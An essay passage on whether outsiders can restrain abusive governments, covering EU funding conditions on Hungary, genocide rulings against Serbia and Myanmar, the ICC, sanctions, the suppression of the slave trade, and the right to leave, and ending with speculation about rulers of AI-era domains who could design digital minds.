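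The organisations did not assign conditions at random, and they might have threatened to refuse membership mainly where they expected the threat to work. But Kelley found that they were more often involved where domestic opposition was strong, which should have made success less likely. Conditions failed several times in Slovakia under Vladimír Mečiar, a nationalist prime minister whose hold on power depended partly on the policies the EU opposed. Kelley's main measure was legislation, so a government could score well by passing a law without applying it fairly.

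Kelley found no reversals of the reforms she studied, but her data end in 1999, when all four countries were still trying to join the EU. Schimmelfennig (2005) argues in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization* that countries in the region that had violated liberal norms would not have complied for long without the prospect of joining the EU or NATO. Neither study could show what would happen once membership was secure.

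Hungary joined the EU in 2004. Viktor Orbán became prime minister in 2010 with enough seats to rewrite the constitution, and over 16 years he weakened the courts, brought much of the media under his allies' control and steered public contracts to them. Members can suspend a government's voting rights under Article 7 of the EU treaty, but only after all the other governments agree that it has seriously and persistently broken the EU's values. The European Parliament began this process against Hungary in 2018. It stalled, partly because Poland's government, which faced proceedings of its own, promised to protect Orbán. The EU has no procedure for expelling a member.

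Withholding money proved more useful because governments could do it without unanimity. At the end of 2022 they suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026). Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026) reports that this was 55 percent of the commitments to three development programmes, and that the complaints included corrupt public procurement and weak prosecution. Hungary could not get other EU funds until it met separate conditions.

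Orbán had leverage too, because many EU decisions needed his vote. In December 2023 the European Commission released €10.2 billion to Hungary (Portfolio, 2023, *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*). The Commission cited Hungary's judicial reforms, but it acted the day before a summit where other leaders needed Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued over the payment. In 2026 Orbán held up a €90 billion loan to Ukraine for about two months. *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto* (Liboreiro, 2026) reports that Hungary lifted the veto only after he lost that April's election.

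The winner, Péter Magyar, had promised voters that he would recover the frozen money. In May he and the commission's president agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion (Euronews, *Hungary says it has met all conditions*, 2026). His government passed anti-corruption laws, and in October the member states lifted the 2022 measures (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). By then Hungary had lost the rest of the original €6.3 billion to missed deadlines. *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* (Freund, 2026) reports that a delegation of European legislators thought the new laws largely met the conditions but still wanted to see how the laws worked in practice.

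The freeze may have helped Magyar by showing voters that Orbán's misrule was costing the country money. But a weak economy and corruption also gave Hungarians reason to vote against Orbán, so it is hard to tell how much the freeze mattered. Orbán made some concessions to get funds released, but most of the anti-corruption reforms had to wait for his successor, and so depended on the opposition still being able to win an election.

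### Was leverage greatest before the grant?

Latvia and Romania are the clearest evidence that outsiders have more influence over a government while it still needs something from them. Both countries faced similar demands from the same organisation, and the one still waiting to join gave way. In the Congo, outsiders wasted this advantage. Leopold badly needed recognition in 1884 to keep France and Portugal out, but the United States and Germany gave it to him before anyone had agreed on duties towards the inhabitants. South Africa needed much less from the League, because its army already held South West Africa and nobody was likely to remove it.

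The grantor can regain leverage when the recipient wants something new. Belgium wanted Britain to recognise its annexation of the Congo, and Hungary wanted its next payments from the EU budget. A grantor who hands over a benefit in stages therefore keeps something to withhold. The grant can also give the recipient leverage, as Orbán's veto and South Africa's vote on the League's Council did.

Supervision helped most where it did not depend on the accused government. The League's experts read reports that South Africa had written about itself, whereas Casement travelled through the Congo and questioned people there. A right to sue let one determined state act while others were indifferent, so the 1966 ruling was a serious loss. Yet a judgment against South Africa would still have needed other governments to enforce it, and Britain and France were unwilling even to vote to end the mandate.

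Revocation was the most severe of these powers and the hardest to carry out. It could take away South Africa's legal title but could not remove its troops or police. None of the four arrangements included a force that could remove a ruler who refused to go.

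## Can treaties, courts and sanctions restrain an abusive government?

Governments have tried to restrain each other with treaties, lawsuits, criminal trials and economic sanctions, which usually cost less than an invasion. These methods seem to work best on governments that face judges or voters at home, or that care about their reputation abroad. They have rarely stopped a ruler in the middle of a mass killing. The strongest example of outside enforcement is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, which relied on warships as well as law.

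### Human rights treaties

Many treaties work because each side can retaliate. If a country breaks a trade agreement, its partner can raise tariffs. But a government that tortures its own citizens does not directly harm the other countries that signed a treaty against torture, so they have little reason to enforce it. UN committees read governments' reports on their own conduct and recommend changes, but they cannot impose penalties. Cambodia and Rwanda had both joined the Genocide Convention long before their governments committed genocide.

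In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over about four decades. Countries that ratified the treaties did not generally treat people better than similar countries that stayed out, and sometimes seemed to treat them worse. Hathaway suggested that governments can ratify treaties instead of reforming, because they get credit for the promise at once and outsiders seldom check whether they keep it.

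In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons looked for enforcement inside each country instead. Ratification can put a reform on the legislature's agenda, give judges a rule to apply, and give campaigners a promise to organise around. She found the largest effects in countries that were partly democratic or moving towards democracy. People in stable democracies already had most of the protections, while those in firm dictatorships had no independent judges to turn to.

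A treaty can also outlast the dictatorship that signed it. Augusto Pinochet's military government in Chile ratified the Convention against Torture in 1988. Ten years later British police arrested him in London at Spain's request, and Britain's highest court ruled that he had no immunity for torture committed after all three countries had joined the convention. Britain sent him home on health grounds in 2000, but judges in Chile then removed his immunity, and he was facing charges when he died in 2006.

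Hathaway's result may partly reflect better reporting. Suppose a country's police tortured 1,000 people in 1980 and 600 in 2010, but monitors learned of 10 percent of the cases in 1980 and 50 percent in 2010. Reported cases would triple, from 100 to 300, although torture had fallen by 40 percent. Countries also joined more treaties over the same years, so ratification would appear to go with worse abuse. The political scientist Christopher Fariss tried to correct for this in 2014 by combining annual human rights reports with records of mass killings, which researchers can revise as evidence emerges. In his corrected data, countries that ratified the torture convention treated people better.

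David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that the improvement in Fariss's data depends heavily on records of mass killing. Massacres could have become rarer while ordinary police torture continued. Even if Fariss is right, governments that already planned to reform may have been the most willing to ratify. The evidence no longer supports the view that treaties make abuse worse, but it suggests their benefits depend on what people inside the country can do with them.

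### Suing a state for genocide

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Parties to the Genocide Convention accept it in advance for disputes about that treaty, unless they opt out of the relevant article. Bosnia relied on this in March 1993, when it sued the government in Belgrade for supporting the Bosnian Serb army. Within weeks the judges ordered Belgrade to do everything in its power to prevent genocide. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb troops murdered some 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica.

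In its final ruling in *Bosnia v. Serbia* in 2007, the International Court of Justice found that the Srebrenica massacre was genocide, but that Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed it. Serbia had still broken its duty to prevent genocide. That duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, and it applies beyond the state's own borders. The state must then use every means reasonably available. What it has to do depends on its influence over the likely killers, so Serbia, which had paid and armed the Bosnian Serbs, had to do far more than a distant country would. A state that does all it reasonably can has met the duty even if the killing goes ahead.

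The judges added that a state may use only lawful means, so the duty to prevent genocide does not authorise an invasion. They also awarded Bosnia no compensation, because it had not shown that Serbian pressure would have stopped the massacre. This is very hard to prove, because there is little evidence of what a government could have achieved if it never tried.

The Gambia, a West African country, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in 2019 over the Myanmar army's attacks on the Rohingya. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had suffered no injury. Bangladesh had been injured, because it was sheltering the refugees, but it had opted out of the article that allows lawsuits. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ruled by fifteen votes to one that every party to the convention has a common interest in preventing genocide and may sue over it. The court had refused Ethiopia and Liberia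 a similar right over South West Africa in 1966.

On 19 November 2026, the UN's top court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, its first such finding against a state, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). The judges accepted an estimate that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya. The guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* adds that the attackers had wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages. The judges also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide, to punish those responsible and to pass the laws the Genocide Convention requires. They rejected the claim that it had directly and publicly incited private individuals to commit genocide.

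The judges disagreed mainly about intent. To find genocide from a pattern of conduct, they had to conclude that an intent to destroy the group was the only reasonable explanation. The six dissenters accepted that the army had committed serious violations, but thought it might have meant to expel the Rohingya or punish them collectively. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, likewise complain that the ruling makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The distinction matters in court because the Genocide Convention gives the judges no power to rule on those other crimes. A strict test therefore lets a state escape judgment under the convention by showing that it may have intended only to expel its victims.

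The judges ordered Myanmar to make it safe for the refugees to return and to give back their property or provide a substitute. Myanmar must also compensate them for losses it cannot make good in this way. Within two years it must tell the judges what it has restored and what compensation it proposes, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) notes that the court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. One reason the judges feared the crimes could happen again was Myanmar's "continuing and structural exclusion" of the Rohingya. But they declined to order Myanmar to give all Rohingya citizenship, so refugees who return without it would still depend on the state that expelled them.

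Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). If Myanmar refuses to comply, the court can report this to the Security Council, where China could veto any action. The government may also be unable to comply, because by the end of 2024 a rebel group, the Arakan Army, had captured most of the area the refugees had fled. About 1.2 million Rohingya now live in Bangladesh. The ruling gives them a legal claim that a later government might honour, but it came nine years after the massacres.

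### Prosecuting leaders

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals instead of states. It opened in 2002 and can prosecute atrocity crimes committed by its members' citizens or on its members' territory, if national courts are unwilling or unable to do so. The Security Council can also refer cases from elsewhere, as it did for Darfur and Libya. The ICC has no police, so it depends on governments to arrest suspects.

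*Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons, 2016) examines killings of civilians from 1989 to 2011 in countries with recent civil wars. Governments tended to kill fewer civilians if they had joined the court, and when its prosecutor was more active. Rebels responded less, except for groups that wanted foreign governments to see them as legitimate. Jo and Simmons argue that leaders fear losing support at home and abroad as well as going to prison, which may explain how a court with so few convictions could have any effect.

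Governments that join the court may already intend to behave better, and statistical controls cannot fully account for this. The threat of prosecution also gives rulers who cannot expect a safe exile more reason to fight on. Idi Amin left Uganda when his capital fell and lived safely in Saudi Arabia until his death. Daniel Krcmaric found in 2018 that leaders responsible for atrocities had become much less likely to go into exile since Pinochet's arrest, while other leaders fled about as often as before.

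The court's most prominent defendant is Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, whose trial opened on 30 November 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of crimes against humanity in a campaign against suspected drug dealers and users. They list 84 murders as a sample of the killings, which police put at more than 6,000 and human rights groups at up to 30,000 (ABC News, *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court*, 2026). He denies authorising unlawful killings. The Philippines left the court in 2019, but the court can still try crimes committed before then.

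Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on an International Criminal Court warrant in March 2025, after his family's alliance with his successor had collapsed. In October 2025 the court convicted Ali Kushayb, a militia leader, of crimes committed in Darfur more than twenty years earlier, but Sudan had still not handed over Omar al-Bashir, its president at the time of those crimes. Leaders in office have been safer. Mongolia welcomed Vladimir Putin in 2024 and Hungary welcomed Benjamin Netanyahu in 2025, although both countries were members of the court and it had issued warrants for both men.

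The warrant for Netanyahu and an earlier investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan brought the court into conflict with the United States. The Trump administration had already sanctioned about a dozen court staff when it announced sanctions against the whole institution on 9 October 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to dismantle it "piece by piece", according to AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026). *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the United States plans to punish companies and individuals that provide services to the court from April 2027. The court needs banks and software suppliers, and many of them cannot afford to lose American business.

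The American government, which never joined the court, also objects on legal grounds, because it thinks the court should try only citizens of member states. But states already prosecute foreigners for crimes on their own soil, and under the American rule, a non-member's army could commit atrocities in a member state without facing trial at the court. Van den Berg reports that some diplomats would consider clarifying the court's power over sitting leaders of non-member states.

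Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad all announced within about a year that they would withdraw from the International Criminal Court. Chad did so four days after a call in which an American official asked it to reconsider its membership, according to *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026). Chad also gave its own reasons, complaining that the court's work was "limited and uneven" and focused on Africa (The Straits Times, *Chad joins growing list of countries to withdraw from ICC*, 2026). The court still had 125 members in November, but it had ousted its chief prosecutor. If Jo and Simmons are right that deterrence depends partly on the court's reputation, these troubles could weaken deterrence even before the new sanctions begin.

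### Economic sanctions

Sanctions are supposed to make abuse too expensive for a government, or to turn its supporters against it. The economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues studied 115 uses of sanctions between 1914 and 1990, for all kinds of goals, and judged that 40 had succeeded. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 and accepted only five. In most of the other 35, he thought, the target had given in to force or had made no real concession.

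Sanctions may make repression worse. Dursun Peksen studied sanctions from 1981 to 2000 and found that they were associated with more killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment, even when their stated purpose was to improve human rights. Broad sanctions did more damage than limited ones. A ruler with less money to buy loyalty may rely more on fear, and shortages give more power to officials who control food and jobs.

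But governments usually impose sanctions on regimes that are already getting more violent. When the economists Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier tried to correct for this in a 2020 study of American sanctions, they no longer found harm to basic human rights, but they found no general improvement either.

Sanctions can also hurt the people they are meant to help. Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot (2025) estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* that sanctions imposed without the UN are associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, roughly half of them among children under five. They found no clear effect for UN sanctions. Countries under sanctions often also have wars and incompetent rulers, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the sanctions.

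Iraq is a reason for caution about such figures. In the 1990s, surveys suggested that UN sanctions had contributed to the deaths of about half a million Iraqi children. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli showed in 2017 that later surveys found no such rise in child mortality, and concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the earlier data. Iraqis still suffered severe shortages, and the sanctions did not remove Saddam.

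Apartheid South Africa is the usual example of sanctions succeeding. Foreign banks refused to renew its loans in 1985, and many governments restricted trade with it. White business leaders began to press for negotiations, and white voters could remove the government. But Black South Africans had made the country increasingly hard to govern, and the end of the Cold War reduced the government's fear of communism. Sanctions probably helped a domestic movement that was already strong.

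### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

When Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, British ships were carrying more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than any other country's. Britain then spent sixty years trying to end other countries' slave trading. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that the effort cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year, more than twice the 0.7 percent that the UN asks rich countries to give in aid, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it.

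The 1.8 percent figure includes lost trade and higher sugar prices as well as naval spending, so it depends on a guess about how much Britain's colonies would have earned if they had kept importing slaves. Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence largely to religious reformers, who saw slavery as a national sin and whose votes successive governments needed.

Sovereignty was an obstacle even at sea. In wartime the British navy could stop foreign merchant ships, but in 1817 a British judge ruled that it had no right to search the French slave ship *Le Louis* in peacetime. Britain therefore needed other governments' permission. It paid Portugal £300,000 and Spain £400,000 as part of agreements to restrict the slave trade. By 1818 both countries and the Netherlands had signed treaties with Britain that let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships.

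Mixed courts in Sierra Leone, Havana, Rio de Janeiro and elsewhere decided what happened to captured ships. Each had judges from both countries, who drew lots to choose an arbitrator if they disagreed. The legal scholar Jenny Martinez counts more than 600 cases, in which the courts freed almost 80,000 people. The courts could confiscate a ship but not punish its crew. Many of the freed people then had to work for years as apprentices, and some in Cuba and Brazil lived much like slaves.

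Slave traders adapted to each rule. The early treaties allowed seizure only if slaves were on board, so some captains threw captives into the sea when a warship approached. Later treaties let the navy seize ships that carried shackles, extra water casks or planks for a slave deck. Traders also flew the flags of countries that had not agreed to searches, especially the United States, which did not agree until 1862.

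After Brazil let an agreement lapse that had allowed Britain to search its ships, Parliament authorised the navy in 1845 to seize Brazilian slave ships without Brazil's consent. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian ports and burned or captured vessels. Brazil's government passed a new ban on the slave trade that September and enforced it. The number of enslaved people brought to Brazil fell from more than 50,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851. Some Brazilian politicians already wanted to end the trade, but Brazil had mostly ignored its own 1831 ban until the British warships came.

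During its campaign against the slave trade, the British navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed roughly 150,000 people. In the same period, traders shipped about three million Africans towards the Americas. Patrols made the trade riskier, but it ended only when Brazil and then Cuba, under Spanish rule, closed their markets. The campaign also helped Britain expand its empire. The navy attacked Lagos in 1851 and replaced its ruler, citing the slave trade, and Britain annexed the city ten years later.

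Slavery on land was much harder to stop. A slave ship spent weeks on the open ocean, where no government held territory, and could be identified by its equipment. Britain had the world's strongest navy and could stop one ship without fighting the country that owned it. A plantation lay inside a state, under laws that protected the owner, and its enslaved workers lived there permanently. To free them against that state's will, Britain would have had to invade and then keep officials in every district. Even in its own colonies, Britain compensated slave owners when it abolished slavery in the 1830s.

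Ending the slave trade weakened slavery where deaths outnumbered births, as in Brazil, but Brazilian slavery lasted until 1888. In the United States, the enslaved population grew without imports and reached about four million by 1860. Their cotton supplied most of Britain's mills, and Britain made no attempt to free them.

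## Can a right to leave protect the people inside?

Outsiders who cannot free people inside another state may still be able to take in those who escape. If everyone could leave, nobody abroad would need to decide which rulers were bad enough to fight, and rulers who wanted to keep their subjects would have a reason to treat them well. Some political thinkers therefore accept almost any community as long as its members may leave. History suggests that leaving protects those who manage it, but the worst rulers have usually tried to stop people from leaving, and other governments have sometimes helped those rulers by sending fugitives back.

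### Communities that anyone may leave

The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known case for this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked readers to imagine designing a world whose inhabitants could each leave for any other world they could imagine. He called a world an "association" if everyone in it was free to leave, and an "east-berlin" if some were not. He argued that no association could last under a tyrant, because the other members would set up the same association without him. Associations would also compete for useful members, so each person would receive about as much as they contributed.

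Nozick thought the nearest real equivalent was a minimal state containing many different communities. A community could ban books or require members to share all their income, although the state could not. A central authority would stop communities from attacking each other and enforce each person's right to leave. He admitted that moving costs money in the real world, and that some communities would try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

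His argument about tyrants depends heavily on how much people lose by moving. Suppose a worker produces 100 units a year, and another community would let her keep all of it. If she would lose nothing by moving, her ruler cannot take anything without driving her away. If she would lose friends, property and wages worth 30 units a year to her, he can take almost 30 and she will still stay. A ruler who wants more than that can make leaving harder.

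Chandran Kukathas relies even more heavily on exit. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, he describes a free society as a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them. In his metaphor, liberal society is the sea and its associations are the islands. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the society is liberal because people can create islands and move between them, even if life on some islands is not liberal at all. Most liberals think freedom of association and exit are necessary, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking they are enough.

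Suppose a religious group confines women to the home. Kukathas thinks that a state that banned the practice would force other members to act against their consciences, and that the women do not suffer the same wrong as long as they may freely leave (Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience*).

Scott Alexander gives the central authority more to do in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). He imagines a wizard who reveals a chain of empty islands where any like-minded group can found a colony. A united government, UniGov, prevents wars and pollution between the colonies. It also gives anyone who asks a free ticket out, and destroys any city that uses coercion to keep people in. A UniGov representative teaches every child a class about the other communities and how to reach them. UniGov's capital admits anyone, so a person whom every other island rejects still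 has somewhere to go.

### People who cannot easily leave

The legal philosopher Green (1995) warned in *Internal Minorities and their Rights* that a society which leaves its groups alone may become a "mosaic of tyrannies". Green was concerned with minorities inside minority groups, such as dissenters in a small sect. Leaving a religion or culture can be so painful that staying is poor evidence of consent.

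Kukathas sets a much lower standard for freedom to leave. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* explains, he counts people as free to leave if nobody physically restrains them, however much they would lose by going. By that standard, a desperately poor woman whose husband torments her, and who is terrified of the outside world, is free to go. The distinction between having a lot to lose and being forced to stay has some merit, since people with a generous employer would also lose a lot by leaving, yet they are not imprisoned. But Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, argue that people need the capability to leave as well as a right not to be stopped.

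The political theorist Susan Moller Okin made a similar argument about women in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry early and learn to see obedience as part of who they are. So the people with the most reason to leave may be the least able to. This also weakens them inside the group, because leaders have less need to listen to members who cannot credibly threaten to leave. Okin wanted women to have a say in their group's rules as well as a way out, so that they would not have to choose between their rights and their culture.

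A person can also leave a group without escaping its power. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a hypothetical white association that ostracises a family, along with any white person who refuses to join in. Its members are only exercising their freedom not to associate, but together they can maintain something close to apartheid.

Children raise the hardest problem, because their upbringing affects whether they will ever want to leave. Nozick described an extreme version, in which the designer of an imaginary world fills it with people whose greatest wish is to be slaves there, so no other world could tempt them away. He excluded this case with a rule that designers may not knowingly build in such wishes. Real parents have much less control, but they can keep a child from learning that other ways of life exist. Nozick thought someone had to inform children of their alternatives,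 though he did not settle how.

In *Liberty and the Challenge of Diversity*, Kukathas (2018) argues that if Alf interferes with Bob and Bob does not object, outsiders have no grounds for stopping Alf unless they have good reason to think Bob would want their help. In his view, how Bob came to accept the interference doesn't matter. Kukathas would therefore leave education to whoever is willing to provide it, and he accepts the risk that many people may grow up placing little value on freedom.

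In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let parents from the Amish, a strict Christian community, take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Most Amish children choose to join the church as adults, but that does not show whether they like the life they know or lack the education to manage in another one. The political theorist William Galston argued that people have a meaningful right to leave only if they know of alternatives, can assess them, are free of brainwashing, and can take part in another way of life.

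### The danger of a power that corrects everyone

Kukathas's main reply to his critics is that correcting local tyrants would take a power strong enough to overrule them all, and nobody could check that power. Small powers check each other because they compete and their members can defect to a rival. He argues that a stronger power might suppress the local tyrants without helping their victims, or collude with some of them at everyone else's expense. He also doubts that a state can reliably educate people into the citizens it wants.

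Canada's treatment of Indigenous peoples supports this fear. From the 1880s until the 1990s, the government funded residential schools to assimilate Indigenous children. About 150,000 children attended, many against their parents' wishes. Thousands died, and many others suffered abuse.

But a right to leave needs an enforcer too. Kukathas allows outsiders to use force to help someone who wants protection from interference, so somebody must be strong enough to enter a community and bring that person out. UniGov has a narrower task than a state that reforms every group, and outsiders could more easily see if it went beyond that task. However, an army that can destroy any city might not stay within its mandate. Nozick recognised the problem of controlling his central authority but wrote that he had nothing special to add to the existing literature on it.

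### The Fugitive Slave Act

In the United States, the central government used its power to return people who had escaped slavery. Enslaved people had strong reasons to leave the South, but the census recorded only 1,011 escapes in the year to June 1850, about one for every 3,200 enslaved people. Even if officials missed most escapes, very few people got away. Patrols checked the roads for anyone travelling without a pass, and several states banned teaching enslaved people to read.

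Frederick Douglass, later a leading abolitionist, had unusual advantages when he escaped slavery in 1838. He lived in Baltimore, near the free states, and his enslaver's wife had begun teaching him to read before her husband stopped the lessons. He travelled north with a free Black sailor's papers and money from his fiancée.

The US Constitution required free states to hand back people who had escaped slavery, but many northern officials obstructed this. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 therefore put federal commissioners in charge. Accused fugitives could not testify or have a jury trial. A commissioner earned $10 for sending a person into slavery and $5 for releasing them, supposedly because a return involved more paperwork. Anyone who helped a fugitive risked six months in prison and a $1,000 fine. In December 1850 a commissioner in Philadelphia sent a free man, Adam Gibson, to Maryland,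 where the supposed owner said Gibson was the wrong person.

The historian Stanley Campbell found records of cases involving about 330 people under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, most of whom were returned to slavery. The threat of capture affected many more, and thousands of Black northerners moved to Canada, which rarely returned fugitives. After the Civil War began, Congress barred Union soldiers from sending people back, and perhaps half a million escaped to the army's lines, which shows that they had not consented to slavery by failing to leave earlier.

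Kukathas could cite the act as an example of a strong government siding with local tyrants. But ending slavery in the South required that same government's army.

### The Berlin Wall

About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and August 1961, roughly one in seven of its population. Half were under 25, and many were doctors or engineers. The government had fortified the main border with West Germany in 1952, but people could still cross from East to West Berlin by underground train. In July 1961 alone, about 30,000 left.

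On 13 August the government closed the border in Berlin and began building the Wall. Over the next 27 years, about 600,000 people left, most with official permission, and many of those were pensioners whose labour the state no longer needed. Only about 40,000 escaped directly across the fortified borders. Average departures fell from around 225,000 a year to 22,000, about 1,500 of them direct escapes. At least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall, most while trying to flee.

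The East German government responded to losing its workers, as the theory predicts, but by locking them in. It also got rid of critics by letting them leave. From the 1960s, West Germany paid for the release of more than 30,000 political prisoners from East Germany, most of whom moved to the West. The economist Albert Hirschman warned in 1970 that exit can weaken protest, because the people most willing to complain may be the first to go.

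In East Germany in 1989, exit and protest reinforced each other. Hungary, which had previously sent back East Germans caught trying to cross to the West, opened its border with Austria to them in September. Tens of thousands left within weeks, while growing crowds at home demanded reform. The Wall opened on 9 November, and the government held free elections the following March. But the regime had also lost Soviet support, and it could no longer count on surviving a revolt without it.

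### North Koreans in China

North Koreans may not leave without permission, and the border with South Korea is heavily mined, so most who escape cross into China first. South Korea regards them as its own citizens and has admitted about 34,000, roughly seven in ten of them women. Women often find it easier to slip away because they are less tied to state workplaces. But leaving does not always make them free, because traffickers sell many of them to Chinese men as wives.

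China treats North Koreans who cross the border as illegal economic migrants and sends back those it catches. In 2014 a UN commission of inquiry found that returnees faced torture, prison camps and sometimes execution, and that officials forced women pregnant by Chinese men to have abortions. Human rights groups reported that China returned about 500 people in October 2023, after North Korea reopened its border following the pandemic. Arrivals in South Korea fell from more than 2,900 in 2009 to 63 in 2021, then recovered only to around 200 a year.

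### What exit requires

The obstacles differed in the three cases:

| | Enslaved Americans, 1850s | East Germans after August 1961 | North Koreans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of somewhere better | Limited by bans on literacy | Widespread, since most could watch Western television | Limited by bans on foreign media |
| Means to leave | Few had money or travel papers | Most could afford the journey | Many need thousands of dollars for smugglers |
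| A border that opens | Patrols and passes | Closed to most people of working age | Closed without permission |
| Somewhere that admits them | Canada, and some northern communities | West Germany | South Korea, usually by way of a third country |
| No forced return | Not safe in the northern states | Safe in the West, but not in Hungary until 1989 | Not safe in China |

If one barrier stops people from leaving, good conditions in other respects cannot make up for it. East Germans knew about the West, could afford to get there and had an automatic right to live there, but closing the border cut departures by about nine-tenths. Wealth can also help people leave, so it mattered that the Peace of Augsburg let dissenting subjects sell their property before they left.

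Permission to leave did not protect Jews in Nazi Germany who had nowhere to go. Until 1941 the government pressed Jews to emigrate while taking most of their property, and other countries were reluctant to admit refugees without money. In 1939 Cuba turned away most of the 937 passengers on the liner *St. Louis*, nearly all of them Jewish, and the United States and Canada would not take them either. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands eventually took them in, but Germany overran the last three the next year, and 254 of the passengers died in the Holocaust.

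Even when people are free to leave, that freedom may do little about milder abuses. Slate Star Codex points out that hardly any Americans move to Canada over politics, though many say they prefer its policies. Friends, jobs and homes keep them where they are. A right to leave is therefore better at limiting severe oppression than at making rulers govern well, but the most oppressive rulers also have the strongest reason to take it away.

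### What refugee law guarantees and omits

The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to leave any country, including one's own. A later treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, makes this right binding on its members, though they may restrict it for reasons such as national security. Neither document requires other countries to admit foreigners. A draft of the declaration included a right to "be granted" asylum, but the final version has a right to seek and enjoy it instead.

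The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country with a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion. Article 33 forbids governments to send refugees back to a place where their life or freedom would be in danger for one of those reasons. It makes exceptions for people who threaten national security or have committed particularly serious crimes, but the UN's torture convention bans sending anyone, including those people, to a place where they face a real risk of torture.

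China joined the Refugee Convention in 1982, but it describes North Koreans who enter the country as economic migrants. Even so, someone who left home to find food can become a refugee if their government would treat leaving as disloyalty and persecute them for it. Unless China consents, however, no international court can order it to stop sending North Koreans back.

The law therefore protects people mainly once they have reached another country, which gives governments a reason to stop them from arriving. Many governments refuse visas to likely asylum seekers and fine airlines that carry passengers without visas. In 1993 the US Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that the ban on return did not apply to Haitians the coast guard had stopped on the high seas. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled the opposite way on Italian patrols in the Mediterranean, but under a European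 treaty that does not bind the United States.

Someone still trapped in their own country is not a refugee under the convention, however badly the government treats them. They may have a right to leave, but no other state has a duty under refugee law to get them out.

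## How would a share of an AI-era future differ from a state?

The holder of a share could have more power over its inhabitants than any government has had over its subjects. A holder could shape what the inhabitants want and rule them without help from any of them, perhaps in a place no army could reach. But a holder would have fewer reasons to exploit anyone. People could also agree on rules before the first share exists, which they had no chance to do with states.

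### Inhabitants made to order

Governments mostly inherit their subjects. Pol Pot could kill Cambodians, but he could not create more of them or make them love him. Someone who held a share of the future and had enough computers could create new subjects and make them devoted. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could give a digital mind preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as wanting someone to press a red button once. The mind could probably endorse that preference and feel joy when the button was pressed. They discuss this as a way to make minds well off with few resources, but the same technique could be used to make servants who want only to serve, or victims who never ask to leave.

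If the minds living in a share were designed, several of the tests that outsiders have used to judge rulers would fail. Walzer took a regime's survival as a sign that it had some local support, but a designed population might support any regime. Kukathas would have outsiders intervene only for people who would want their help, and these minds might never want help or wish to leave. Nozick's rule against designing willing slaves would protect them only if someone could enforce it. Outsiders would need to find out how the minds felt rather than what they had agreed to, and no one has a reliable way to do that.

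Abuse would also have no natural end. Many mass killings on Earth stopped because the killers had killed everyone they targeted, but the holder of a share could restore the victims from backups and kill them again.

The power to design minds could also reduce suffering. A holder who wanted workers, or soldiers for a simulated war, could use programs that feel nothing, provided someone could identify such programs. A holder who was indifferent to suffering would accept these substitutes, but one who wanted to cause real pain would not.

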